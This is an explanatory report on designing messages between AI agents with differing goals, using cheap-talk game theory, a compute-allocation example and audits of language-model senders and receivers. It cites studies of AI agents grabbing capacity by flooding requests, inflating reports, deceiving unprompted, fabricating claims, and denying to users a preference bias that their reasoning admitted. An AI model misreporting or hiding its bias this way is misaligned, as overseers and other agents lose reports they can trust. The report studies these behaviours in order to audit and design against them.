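# Designing messages between AI agents: trusted relays, added noise and structured dialogue

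## What agents with different goals can tell each other

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, today mostly running on language models, that divide a job and coordinate by sending each other messages. Usually one agent knows something that another needs to act. If both want the same thing, the informed agent can say what it knows. If their goals differ slightly, the informed agent may gain by slanting its report, and an agent that expects this will discount what it hears. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s under the name cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, not binding and impossible for the listener to check. They have worked out how much information such messages can convey and, less obviously, how changing the channel between the two agents can let them share more.

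### A project agent and a compute allocator

Suppose an organisation runs many AI projects on one pool of processors. A project agent plans the work of a single project and knows how much compute it needs. An allocator agent, which is responsible for the whole pool, decides how much the project gets. The project agent is responsible only for its own project, and it wants somewhat more compute than the allocator would grant even with full knowledge, because extra compute speeds up its work but leaves less for other projects.

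Parts of this system already exist. Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues (2019) built *Themis*, a scheduler in which machine-learning jobs bid for graphics processors (GPUs) at a central arbiter. One cluster operator had told them that under an earlier policy of asking people to play nice "there were always individuals who would ignore the rules". For AI agents, such a system is still partly a forecast. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that work under a compute budget and ideally negotiate for more when it runs low. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some experimental evidence. It describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests to get their own jobs through, and in one run 2.4 million requests led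 to 117 accepted jobs. These agents were grabbing capacity rather than misreporting, but they showed the same tendency to favour their own jobs.

The allocator could often observe what an agent knows directly, but doing so takes resources. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats it as a basic feature of these systems that agents pick up information that is hard for the delegator to observe, and that they may or may not share it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls misreporting strategic when it raises the agent's own payoff but harms the system, and adds that even a small gap between individual and team goals can be enough to motivate it.

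*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. The project agent is the sender and the allocator is the receiver. The state θ is the share of the pool that the project should get from the allocator's point of view. In most worked examples, θ lies between 0 and 1 and the receiver initially considers every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action a, here the share it grants. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)². The sender's loss is (a − θ − b)², where the bias b is how far the sender's ideal action lies above the receiver's.

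A real project's needs have many dimensions. In a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the professor treats θ as a summary of them, namely the receiver's ideal action given all the details. Squaring the error penalizes large mistakes much more heavily than small ones, and it treats granting too much and granting too little alike.

With b = 1/4, if a project needs 0.4 of the pool, the allocator wants to grant 0.4 and the agent wants to receive 0.65. They disagree about the amount but agree that needier projects should get more, and everything below depends on that agreement. A job applicant who wants the offer whatever the facts are has no such agreement with the employer, so saying "I'm a good worker" doesn't help the applicant.

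### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the sender reports θ exactly and the receiver believes it. A sender whose project needs 0.4 but who wants 0.65 can then do better by reporting 0.65, since the receiver will grant it. A receiver that knows the bias might subtract 0.25 from every report, but the sender would then report 0.9 to still get 0.65. Each correction leads to more inflation, until reports cluster at the top of the range.

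No code, however cleverly worded, can fully reveal the state in equilibrium, that is, when neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the receiver could work out the state from the message, a sender in state θ could send the message that belongs to state θ + b, and the receiver would take the sender's favourite action. "Announce the truth plus my bias" is one such code and fails for the same reason. Even so, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models report in almost exactly this way when put in the sender's role.

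The unravelling hurts the sender as well. A receiver that reads messages correctly sets its action equal to the expected state, so the average action equals the average state, 1/2, whatever the sender does. It follows that in equilibrium the sender's average loss is the receiver's average loss plus b², a result that *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses throughout. At b = 1/4, if the sender reported honestly and the receiver believed it, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose 1/16, or 0.0625. If no information gets through, the receiver loses 1/12 (about 0.083) and the sender loses 1/12 + 1/16 (about 0.146). Before learning the state, the sender would therefore prefer to commit to honesty, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so. If a builder's protocol lowers the receiver's average loss while leaving the receiver free to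 choose its action, it lowers the sender's average loss by the same amount.

### Why intervals survive

Vaguer messages can be credible when exact ones are not. If the sender can say only "low" or "high", with some cutoff between them, the receiver's best action is the midpoint of the interval indicated by the message. The sender can't raise the grant slightly by exaggerating. It has to choose between two actions that are far apart, and the higher one may be more than even the sender wants.

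With a bias of 1/10 and a cutoff at 0.5, the receiver grants 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". A sender in state 0.45 wants 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75, so it says "high", as does every sender above 0.4. The true cutoff is therefore 0.4, and a receiver that realises this grants 0.2 and 0.7 instead. The sender's cutoff then falls to 0.35, then to 0.325 as the receiver keeps adjusting, and settles at 0.3. There the receiver grants 0.15 or 0.65, and a sender in state 0.3 wants 0.4, exactly halfway between them, so the cutoff stops moving.

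Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium looks like this, under assumptions a good deal more general than the ones used here: the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in. (Their published proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to those statements and a repaired proof. The theorem itself was right.)

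The positions of the intervals follow from one condition. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages; otherwise senders just beside the boundary would switch. Call the boundary t, the length of the interval below it L and the length of the interval above it M. The receiver's two actions are the midpoints, t − L/2 and t + M/2. With squared losses, the sender is indifferent when its ideal action t + b lies halfway between them:

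t + b = t + (M − L)/4, and so M = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. The lecture explains that if two neighbouring intervals were equally long, their midpoints would be equally far from the boundary between them, and a sender at that boundary with an upward bias would always choose the higher one. To make the sender indifferent, the upper midpoint has to move up by 2b, which means lengthening its interval by 4b. Large claims are therefore vaguer than small ones, and this vagueness deters senders from making them falsely.

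This rule also limits the number of messages. With j intervals, the first of length L, the lengths add up to jL + 2bj(j − 1), and that sum has to equal 1. So L = 1/j − 2b(j − 1), which is positive only if

b < 1/(2j(j − 1)).

Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12, and four need one below 1/24.

The receiver's loss follows too. Inside an interval of length ℓ the mean squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls into that interval with probability ℓ. Adding up ℓ³/12 over all j intervals gives

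loss = 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3.

The term 1/(12j²) is the error that would remain if the j intervals were equal. The rest of the error arises because the bias makes their lengths unequal.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Interval lengths | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
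| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

At b = 1/10, the sender can credibly use at most two messages. The two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss is 1/48 + 1/100, about 0.031. A single credible "low" or "high" therefore reduces the receiver's loss by more than 60% compared with no message.

At b = 1/4 the first of two intervals would have length 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The slipping cutoff starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25, then to 0.125, and keeps halving. In the end the sender says "high" whatever the state is, so the word carries no information. The receiver grants 0.5 every time and its loss is 1/12, the same as with no channel. The rest of this report uses b = 1/4 as its running example because it leaves the most obvious room for a protocol to help.

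A bigger channel does not solve this problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the theorem for agents that learn from reward. It concludes that the bias alone sets the number of distinguishable messages in equilibrium, and that no architecture can exceed that number.

At every bias, even zero, there is also an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, which economists call babbling. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. The losses in the table are therefore the lowest that plain messages can achieve, and two agents may do worse.

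There are decent reasons to expect the agents to do better than babble. Sender and receiver both prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, so Jain and Roy (2026) argue in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that neither has a reason to settle on a coarser one, though they concede that this does not rule out babbling. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) get a stronger result by requiring monotonic strategies, roughly that higher messages go with higher states and higher actions. Under a standard regularity condition, only one equilibrium then survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and step-by-step best responses, much like the slipping cutoff above, converge to it. However, the requirement assumes that the agents share a sense of "higher" from the start, which seems a mild assumption for agents that already speak English but is a strong one for agents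 that have to invent their own code.

### Three changes to the channel

Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, list what a decision maker can do about a biased expert: communicate more extensively, ask additional experts, or write a contract. A builder of AI agents may have no second agent that knows the project, and no contract that would influence the first. But the builder does control the communication channel, and there are three well-studied ways to change it.

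A trusted relay is a neutral party that takes a private report from the sender and uses a fixed rule, known to both agents, to choose a recommendation for the receiver. The receiver can ignore the recommendation, so the rule must make it best for the sender to report truthfully and for the receiver to follow the recommendation.

A channel with added noise sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one. The probability of this, called the noise level, is fixed in advance. In the model in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), the receiver cannot tell a random message from one the sender intended.

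In structured dialogue, a sender and receiver exchange messages over several rounds under fixed rules, without a third party. Both may send messages in each round, and the receiver acts only after the last round.

Goltsman and colleagues point out that a relay which only forwards or censors reports doesn't help here, because the sender could have forwarded or censored them itself. A useful relay has to randomise some of its recommendations, and at b = 1/4 the best one lowers the receiver's loss from 1/12 to 1/16. Economists call using a relay mediation and distinguish it from arbitration, in which the receiver must take whatever action a fixed rule assigns to the report. Arbitration is the stronger method, but it requires the receiver to give up its freedom to choose.

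### What the model takes for granted

All of these results rest on assumptions that a builder has to check against the actual system.

The receiver knows the bias, and the sender knows that it does. This assumption is sometimes reasonable with people, as when everyone knows that an adviser always favours lower interest rates. For a project agent, the builder has to estimate the bias b, which may change. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build, and wants more excess capacity after good news about demand than after bad news. A project agent near a deadline might behave similarly.

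Both agents also start from the same prior, or view of which states are likely before anyone speaks. The equilibria keep their interval form even if some states are more likely than others, but the 4b rule and the loss formula require all states to be equally likely. An allocator that has mostly seen small projects would respond to "high" by granting something other than the midpoint, and a sender that did not expect this would put its cutoff in the wrong place.

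The formulas also assume that both agents are strategic, meaning that the sender exploits any credulity it finds and the receiver draws the right inference from any pattern in the messages. A sender trained to be honest would convey more than the formulas allow. A receiver that believes every report would also depart from them, and at b = 1/4 it would do better than they predict. The sender's best reply is to inflate each report by b, so the receiver's loss is at most b², or 1/16, compared with 1/12 when both agents are strategic. Strategic behaviour, which economists assume, has to be measured in language models.

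Finally, the model assumes that the losses are fixed, the agents meet only once, and messages are free and impossible to check. If the allocator can read usage logs afterwards and cut the next grant of a project that exaggerated, the messages are no longer cheap talk and the limits above do not apply. *Themis* departs from the model in another way. Its arbiter decides the allocation and holds back part of what each winning job would otherwise get, taking more from a job whose presence harms the others more. Mahajan and colleagues use this to give jobs a reason to bid truthfully. A builder with that kind of control over the resource may not need a more elaborate channel.

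## Checking how the agents report before changing the channel

Relays, noise and structured dialogue are meant for a sender that blurs or distorts its reports as the theory predicts, so it makes sense to check whether the sender does this before building any of them. For example, if the project agent always states its need plus 0.25, its messages reveal the state, even though in theory plain messages convey nothing at b = 1/4. A channel that randomised those messages would lose information.

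### Auditing the sender

In live use only the sender knows the state, but in a test the builder can choose it. The builder draws, say, 200 values between 0 and 1, gives each one to the sender in the form the real system would use, and records the message. Reusing the same 200 values under every prompt keeps luck in the draw from looking like a difference in behaviour. The builder then regresses the number in each message on the true state, which means fitting the line

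stated number = offset + slope × θ.

The line alone can mislead, so the builder also counts the intervals over which the message stays the same. At a bias of 1/10, where the best equilibrium has two intervals, four kinds of sender would produce these results:

| Sender | Slope | Offset | Distinct intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the state | 1 | 0 | No limit |
| Reports the state plus its bias | 1 | 0.1 | No limit |
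| Reports the midpoint of its equilibrium interval | 0.63 | 0.185 | 2 |
| Babbles | 0 | Average of the numbers it states | 1 |

The third sender isn't exaggerating. Its offset of 0.185 comes from fitting a straight line to two flat steps, and only the interval count shows this.

Normalized mutual information measures the share of the uncertainty about the state (here, about which of 20 equal bins it falls in) that the message removes. It ranges from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

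### How language models report

Hasani Balyani and colleagues audited eight models in this way. They registered a design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Later they added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each prompt gave the state, the sender's bias and the sender's aim, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Of the three wordings, one was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff and one stressed honesty. The study made 39,569 calls to the models, including those for some extra conditions described below.

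The models conveyed far more than any equilibrium allows, which economists would call over-revealing:

| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The information falls as the bias grows, as the theory predicts, but it starts near the maximum and stays high. In the regression, the slope was close to 1 and the offset was close to the bias b, so the typical message was the state plus b. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

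Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, at least for the reasoning models. When asked outside the game for the receiver's ideal action and their own, they got both right in 41 of 45 cases. They could also produce the equilibrium intervals when the prompt told them how many there were. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four older models almost never did.

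It is less clear that the models worked out the intervals. As a control, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave them an interval count that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a true equilibrium interval in 9–35% of messages despite the instruction, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been applying a known formula to whatever number it received. The formula is standard, so it is very likely in the training data.

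The main reason for caution in applying these results to a working system is the receiver. It was a statistical decoder fitted afterwards to each sender's own messages, so it automatically removed any constant exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender does better to reveal everything than to use the vaguer equilibrium intervals. At a bias of 0.12, it loses 0.014 rather than 0.050. Telling the models the number of intervals raised their own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. We can't tell from the study what the same models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

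A sender that writes "state plus bias" may be making a clumsy attempt at honesty, or it may be selfish and expect the receiver to take numbers at face value, in which case this is the message it should send. Both explanations predict the same messages here, but they predict different ones once the receiver starts correcting the numbers.

The prompts also stated the bias outright, which real prompts rarely do. The largest bias was less than half the value of 1/4 used in the running example, and developers have released newer models since. A builder would do better to copy the method than to rely on the numbers.

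### A decoding error that hid the intervals

The first version of the analysis gave a false picture of what the reasoning models could do. The registered decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single line to predict the state from that number. This works well when every message is a bare decimal, but the models mixed formats once the prompt mentioned intervals. One message might be "Interval 7", which the decoder read as 7.0, and the next might give a range from 0.51 to 0.74, which it read as 0.51.

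At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated equilibrium intervals correctly to six decimals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals in the messages and a normalized mutual information of 0.17. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues decoded each format separately, the same messages gave six intervals and a normalized mutual information of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

Two other measurement methods were misleading. The registered method for counting intervals penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never return more than two on data between 0 and 1. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, couldn't recover a number such as 0.0592, so messages that revealed almost everything looked like babbling.

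Hasani Balyani and colleagues discovered from the raw text that the registered decoder was misreading mixed formats, an error that nothing in the analysis had revealed. They extracted each stated interval and checked, without a fitted model, whether it matched an equilibrium interval to within 0.005. An auditor can do the same, and can also run the analysis on artificial senders first. The code isn't ready for a language model's messages if it can't find seven intervals in the messages of a program written to use seven, or if it finds structure in random messages. A run at zero bias is another easy check, since an honest sender and a working decoder should recover the state almost perfectly. The embedding-only decoder failed this check.

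A project agent will write messier messages than these, perhaps a paragraph of justification containing several numbers. Requiring the agent to put its requested share in a single numeric field avoids most of this problem, but the auditor should still check whether the surrounding text affects the allocator's decision.

### Subtracting the offset

If the sender adds a constant to its reports, the receiver can subtract it. Suppose an audit at b = 1/4 finds a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.25. When the project agent reports 0.65, the allocator subtracts 0.25 and grants 0.4, the correct amount. The receiver's loss falls from 1/12 to zero, whereas the best relay would leave it at 1/16. Adding noise to this sender's messages would only destroy information.

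The correction works well even when the estimated offset is fairly inaccurate. If the estimate is wrong by e, the loss is e², so an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01. The loss would match that of the best relay only if the error reached 0.25, which is as large as the bias.

If the message format doesn't allow numbers above 1, every project that needs more than 0.75 will report exactly 1. The allocator should then treat a report of 1 as a need between 0.75 and 1, and grant 0.875. The loss is (1/4)³/12, or about 0.001, which hardly matters.

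The correction depends on the sender not reacting to it. A sender that gains from the receiver's actions and can learn how the receiver uses its reports has a reason to write 0.9 instead of 0.65, and the unravelling described earlier starts again. A language model can't adapt this way if it never sees the correction and gets no feedback, but a project agent can if its developers reward it for finishing jobs quickly. A later section covers agents trained by reward inside the game.

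Some evidence suggests that models do respond to incentives when the payoffs are stated. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under different auditing policies. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models switched almost completely between suppressing information and telling the truth, depending on which the policy rewarded. When they were given only a description of the policy and had to work out the best report themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when the policy rewarded it. So a sender might overlook a correction that the prompt merely describes, yet still learn through reward to exploit it.

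Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, found a similar sensitivity without mentioning deception in the prompt. They had 18 models play two-player games in which the model chose an option and then sent the other player a free-form message about its choice. In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player can gain by lying if the other believes the lie. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice more often in this game than in a version where nobody could win anything. Eleven also misreported more often when the message arrived before the other player chose than when it arrived afterward.

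Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their misreporting more to the situation; the statistically significant correlations were roughly 0.5 to 0.6. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. GPT-4 stopped misreporting entirely, while Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often.

These are mostly older models, and the effect of the payoffs survived a correction for multiple comparisons in only four of them. Matching Pennies is also a harsher setting than the compute example, because its players have no common interest. Still, the study is a reason not to treat a constant offset as a fixed trait of a model. A builder who plans to subtract the offset should repeat the audit with a prompt that tells the sender about the subtraction, and again after any further training. An offset that has grown from 0.25 towards 0.5,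 or reports that bunch at 1, would mean that the sender has started to compensate.

### Estimating the bias when nobody states it

The offset is only an indirect sign of the bias, because a sender may inflate its reports by more or less than the amount it wants. The builder needs to know the bias to work out what a relay or a noisy channel could achieve, but in most systems no prompt states it.

The builder can estimate the bias b without having the agents exchange messages. The builder gives both agents the same complete description of a project and lets each choose the grant as if the decision were its own. The difference between their choices estimates b for that project. Repeating this over many projects shows whether the bias is roughly constant, as the formulas assume, or grows when a deadline is near.

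The two choices can differ even when the agents share the same goals, because the project agent may expect the job to take longer than the allocator does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a method for separating these causes without access to a model's internals. It elicits the model's beliefs, estimates from its choices what it values, and attributes losses either to mistaken beliefs or to misaligned preferences. To use this method here, the builder would ask each agent how long the job will take at several levels of compute before asking for its preferred grant. If the forecasts differ, better data may close part of the gap between the agents' choices, and the builder shouldn't count that part as bias.

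Asking an agent directly how much it wants is less reliable than it looks. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models in three domains and found that the monetary values they gave things persistently differed with the type of question. A builder should therefore use several types of question and treat the spread between the answers as part of the uncertainty about b.

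Asking the agent whether it is biased is worse still. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' own preferences influenced the selections they made for users. The models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they had chosen deliberately, but suggested to the user that the choice was random. In general, they denied the bias more often in their answers than in their reasoning. Counting the agent's choices avoids this problem.

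All of this assumes the builder knows what the bias is about. If it might concern something unexpected, such as a preference for one supplier's hardware, an automated investigator can search for it in open-ended conversations. *Distill to Detect* (2026) has a sensible way to score such searches. It runs 30 independent sessions and counts each as a success only if the investigator names the specific preference in its final report. A vague finding such as "the model seems biased" counts as a failure.

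### Auditing the receiver

The builder should test the receiver in the same way. The builder sends the allocator a range of reports, some attributed to a neutral usage monitor and some to a project agent that wants 0.25 more than it should get, and regresses the grant on the reported number. If a sender reports the true state plus 0.25, the right response has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.25. An allocator that grants whatever the agent asks for has an offset of zero, and one that ignores the reports has a slope of zero. As explained earlier, taking every report at face value leads to a smaller loss at this bias than ignoring them all.

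Economists call the first mistake credulity. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) defines it as trusting messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models discount a biased source. In short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine, a person recommended a product to a listener. The scenarios varied how close the two were and how much the recommender was paid. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.91 with a rational model that accounted for both factors, and the other large non-reasoning models reached 0.79 to 0.88. The reasoning models of the time did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72.

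Wu and colleagues then replaced the scenarios with transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlations fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised them to at most 0.31. The models also did better on short transcripts than on long ones. An allocator that properly discounts a request in a simple test may therefore fail to do so when the request is part of a long project report.

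Newer models still trust advisers too readily. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks that required avoiding dangerous websites, marketplace scams or unsafe code changes. On their own, the models solved about 70% of the tasks. Helpful advice from another model raised this by 20 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 41.

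The models could often tell that the advice was bad, but they didn't apply that judgement when choosing what to do. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the ratings averaged −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice.

Robinson and colleagues therefore split the decision into separate queries. One query extracts the advised action, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's wording, and a third picks an action without any advice. A simple formula then weighs the adviser's estimated usefulness against the model's own skill. This method recovered 36 of the lost points, while a plain warning in the prompt recovered 18. When the adviser was helpful, however, the two remedies lowered performance by 17 and 16 points. The study used only 24 tasks, and the advisers were either fully helpful or fully hostile, so it provides little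 evidence about how well a model discounts a sender that wants slightly more than it should.

A single setting can determine which sources an agent believes. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received the same false report and differed only in whether their configuration declared the source trustworthy. The report led the trusting agents to carry out roughly 900 futile actions per run, while the distrusting agents carried out none. The allocator's system prompt is worth checking for such declarations before blaming the model.

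Too much distrust also causes failures. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often a model would pay to check a teammate's work in a survival game, compared with a copy of the same model that had no memory of earlier games. With a teammate that was always right, four of six models cut their checking by about 60–85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut it, from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7. The model that never learned to trust lost every scenario in which the teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the game's penalty for indecision. Models also stayed suspicious for longer after two failures close together than after two far apart. The allocator's discount may therefore depend on its recent history with a project agent, so a test with an empty memory can give the wrong answer.

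*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) compared seven models with the mathematically best policy in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about relying on, checking or helping a partner. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three right in 97% of scenarios, and the others did so in 57–82%. In 32 scenarios where checking was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29. Models skipped worthwhile checks less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the worse models in this respect, did so in 8 of 42 cases. The partners in these two studies were unreliable rather than self-interested, which is a related but different problem.

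### When both agents are strategic

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models as both sender and receiver in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which facts to state and whether to state them truthfully, and it gains if the receiver overestimates some of them. The receiver can check half of the facts with tools, but each check reduces its payoff and the number of checks is limited. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender incurs a penalty if a check exposes a lie. Five models played every combination of sender and receiver, with 90 rounds per pairing.

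Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, calling competence in the two roles "largely inverse." The averages below are from the version with 12 facts. A receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus what it spent on checks, apart from rounding.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
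| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The inverse pattern seems weaker than the phrase suggests. It shows up among four of the models, mainly in the contrast between Kimi and Gemini, but GPT-4.1-mini was below average in both roles. The last two columns show that all five models ended up with nearly the same accuracy, and that almost all the difference in their payoffs came from how much they spent on checking. The poor receivers were therefore wasteful more than gullible. In plain cheap talk there is nothing to check, so this ranking may not apply there.

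GPT-5-mini, the best receiver in the table, also rejected true claims most often. The true claims it rejected made up 22% of the total weight of the facts, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

For a builder who can't check anything, the more useful result comes from a variant of MixTalk in which Mahmud and colleagues switched off all verification and made claims free. With Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply, and the receiver became both more suspicious and less accurate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady "state plus bias" in a one-number test. The MixTalk sender had many facts to choose from and a receiver that might believe it, and either difference could matter. A constant offset in a one-number test therefore doesn't guarantee a constant offset in a system where the sender has more choice in what it reports.

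Results also depended on which models were paired. With 24 facts, no pairing was stable, meaning that in each one either the sender's side or the receiver's side could have done better by switching models. Auditing the two agents separately is therefore not enough. The builder should also run the actual pair on known states and compute the mean squared error of the grants. At b = 1/4, a pair whose error is already below 1/16 is doing better than two fully strategic agents could with the best relay.

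## Working out how much a protocol could gain

The limit of 1/16 at b = 1/4 is one case of a general result. Goltsman and colleagues proved that if both agents are strategic and the receiver stays free to choose its action, no protocol can bring the receiver's loss below

b(1 − b)/3

for any bias up to 1/2. Above 1/2, no protocol helps at all.

The result covers noise and dialogue as well as relays, because a relay could imitate either. The relay would take the sender's report, simulate the noisy channel or the whole conversation, and recommend the action that the receiver would have chosen. A relay or a channel with the right amount of noise can reach the limit at every bias below 1/2. Dialogue with a finite number of rounds can reach it only if the bias is at most 1/8.

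A builder who has estimated b can therefore work out what a protocol could gain before writing any code.

### Why only the lowest sender matters

The proof shows what a good protocol has to do. D is the receiver's average loss, and S₀ is the average loss of a sender whose state is 0. In the running example, that sender's project needs no compute.

An obedient receiver sets its action equal to the expected state given what it has heard, so its average action is 1/2. The variance of its actions and their covariance with the state both equal 1/12 − D, the part of the uncertainty about the state that communication has removed. As explained earlier, the sender's average loss is then D + b².

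Truthful reporting gives a second expression for the sender's average loss. When the state rises slightly above θ, the sender's ideal action rises with it. The sender's report changes too, but a small change from the best report has no first-order effect on its loss. The loss therefore changes at the rate 2(θ + b − y(θ)), where y(θ) is the average action in state θ. Adding up these changes from state 0, averaging over all states and substituting the receiver's figures gives S₀ + b − 2D. The two expressions must be equal, so

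D = b(1 − b)/3 + S₀/3.

The limit follows because S₀ can't be negative. In the formula, a protocol affects the receiver's loss only through S₀, so a protocol is optimal exactly when a sender in state 0 always gets its ideal action, b. Truthfulness ties the sender's loss in each state to its loss in the states just below, so the loss in state 0 sets the level for all the others.

With plain messages at b = 1/4, the receiver always grants 1/2. A sender in state 0 wants 1/4, so S₀ is 1/16. The formula then gives 1/16 + 1/48 = 1/12, which is correct.

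The same formula shows why no protocol helps when the sender's bias b is above 1/2. Under truthful reporting, the average action never falls as the state rises, so in state 0 it is at most the overall average of 1/2. A sender with a bias above 1/2 wants more than that even in state 0, so S₀ is at least (b − 1/2)². Substituting this into the formula gives a loss of at least 1/12, the same as with no communication. If a project agent wants 0.6 of the pool for a project that needs nothing, no relay will make its reports useful.

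### Where plain messages are already good enough

Jain and Roy give the gap between the limit and the best that plain messages can achieve:

(2j²b − 1)²/(12j²),

where j is the largest number of messages possible at that bias. This gap is S₀/3. The lowest of j intervals has length 1/j − 2b(j − 1), and the receiver grants its midpoint. A sender in state 0 wants b, so the grant misses its ideal by 1/(2j) − jb. Squaring that and dividing by 3 gives the gap.

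The gap is zero when b = 1/(2j²), so at 1/2, 1/8, 1/18 and so on. At 1/8, the two equilibrium intervals have lengths 1/4 and 3/4. After "low" the receiver grants 1/8, which is what the lowest sender wants, so a relay would add nothing.

The gap peaks at the biases where the sender is about to lose a message. It is 1/48 at b = 1/4, 1/432 at b = 1/12 and 1/1,728 at b = 1/24. At b = 1/4, the best protocol removes a quarter of the loss. It removes more than a tenth only for biases between about 0.19 and 0.34.

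These figures assume that agents using plain messages reach their best equilibrium. Suppose an audit at b = 1/10 finds that they babble instead, with a loss of 0.083. Getting them to use a credible "low" and "high" would lower the loss to 0.031, and even the best relay would lower it only to 0.030, so the builder should start with the two words.

### Fixing the receiver's action in advance

So far the receiver has been free to ignore the sender's messages. In software, a builder can often remove that freedom by replacing the allocator's judgement with code that turns each request into a grant, called a fixed action rule. Goltsman and colleagues proved that for a bias b of up to 1/2, the best such rule gives the sender whatever it asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b. Randomising the grants can't improve on this.

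At b = 1/4 the cap is 0.75. A project that needs 0.4 gets the 0.65 requested for it. Every project that needs 0.5 or more gets 0.75.

The loss has two parts. In states below 1 − 2b, the grant is too high by exactly b, which contributes (1 − 2b)b². In the remaining states, which cover a length of 2b, the grant is 1 − b. The error there runs evenly from b too high to b too low, so its mean square is b²/3, which contributes 2b³/3. Together they give

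loss = b² − 4b³/3.

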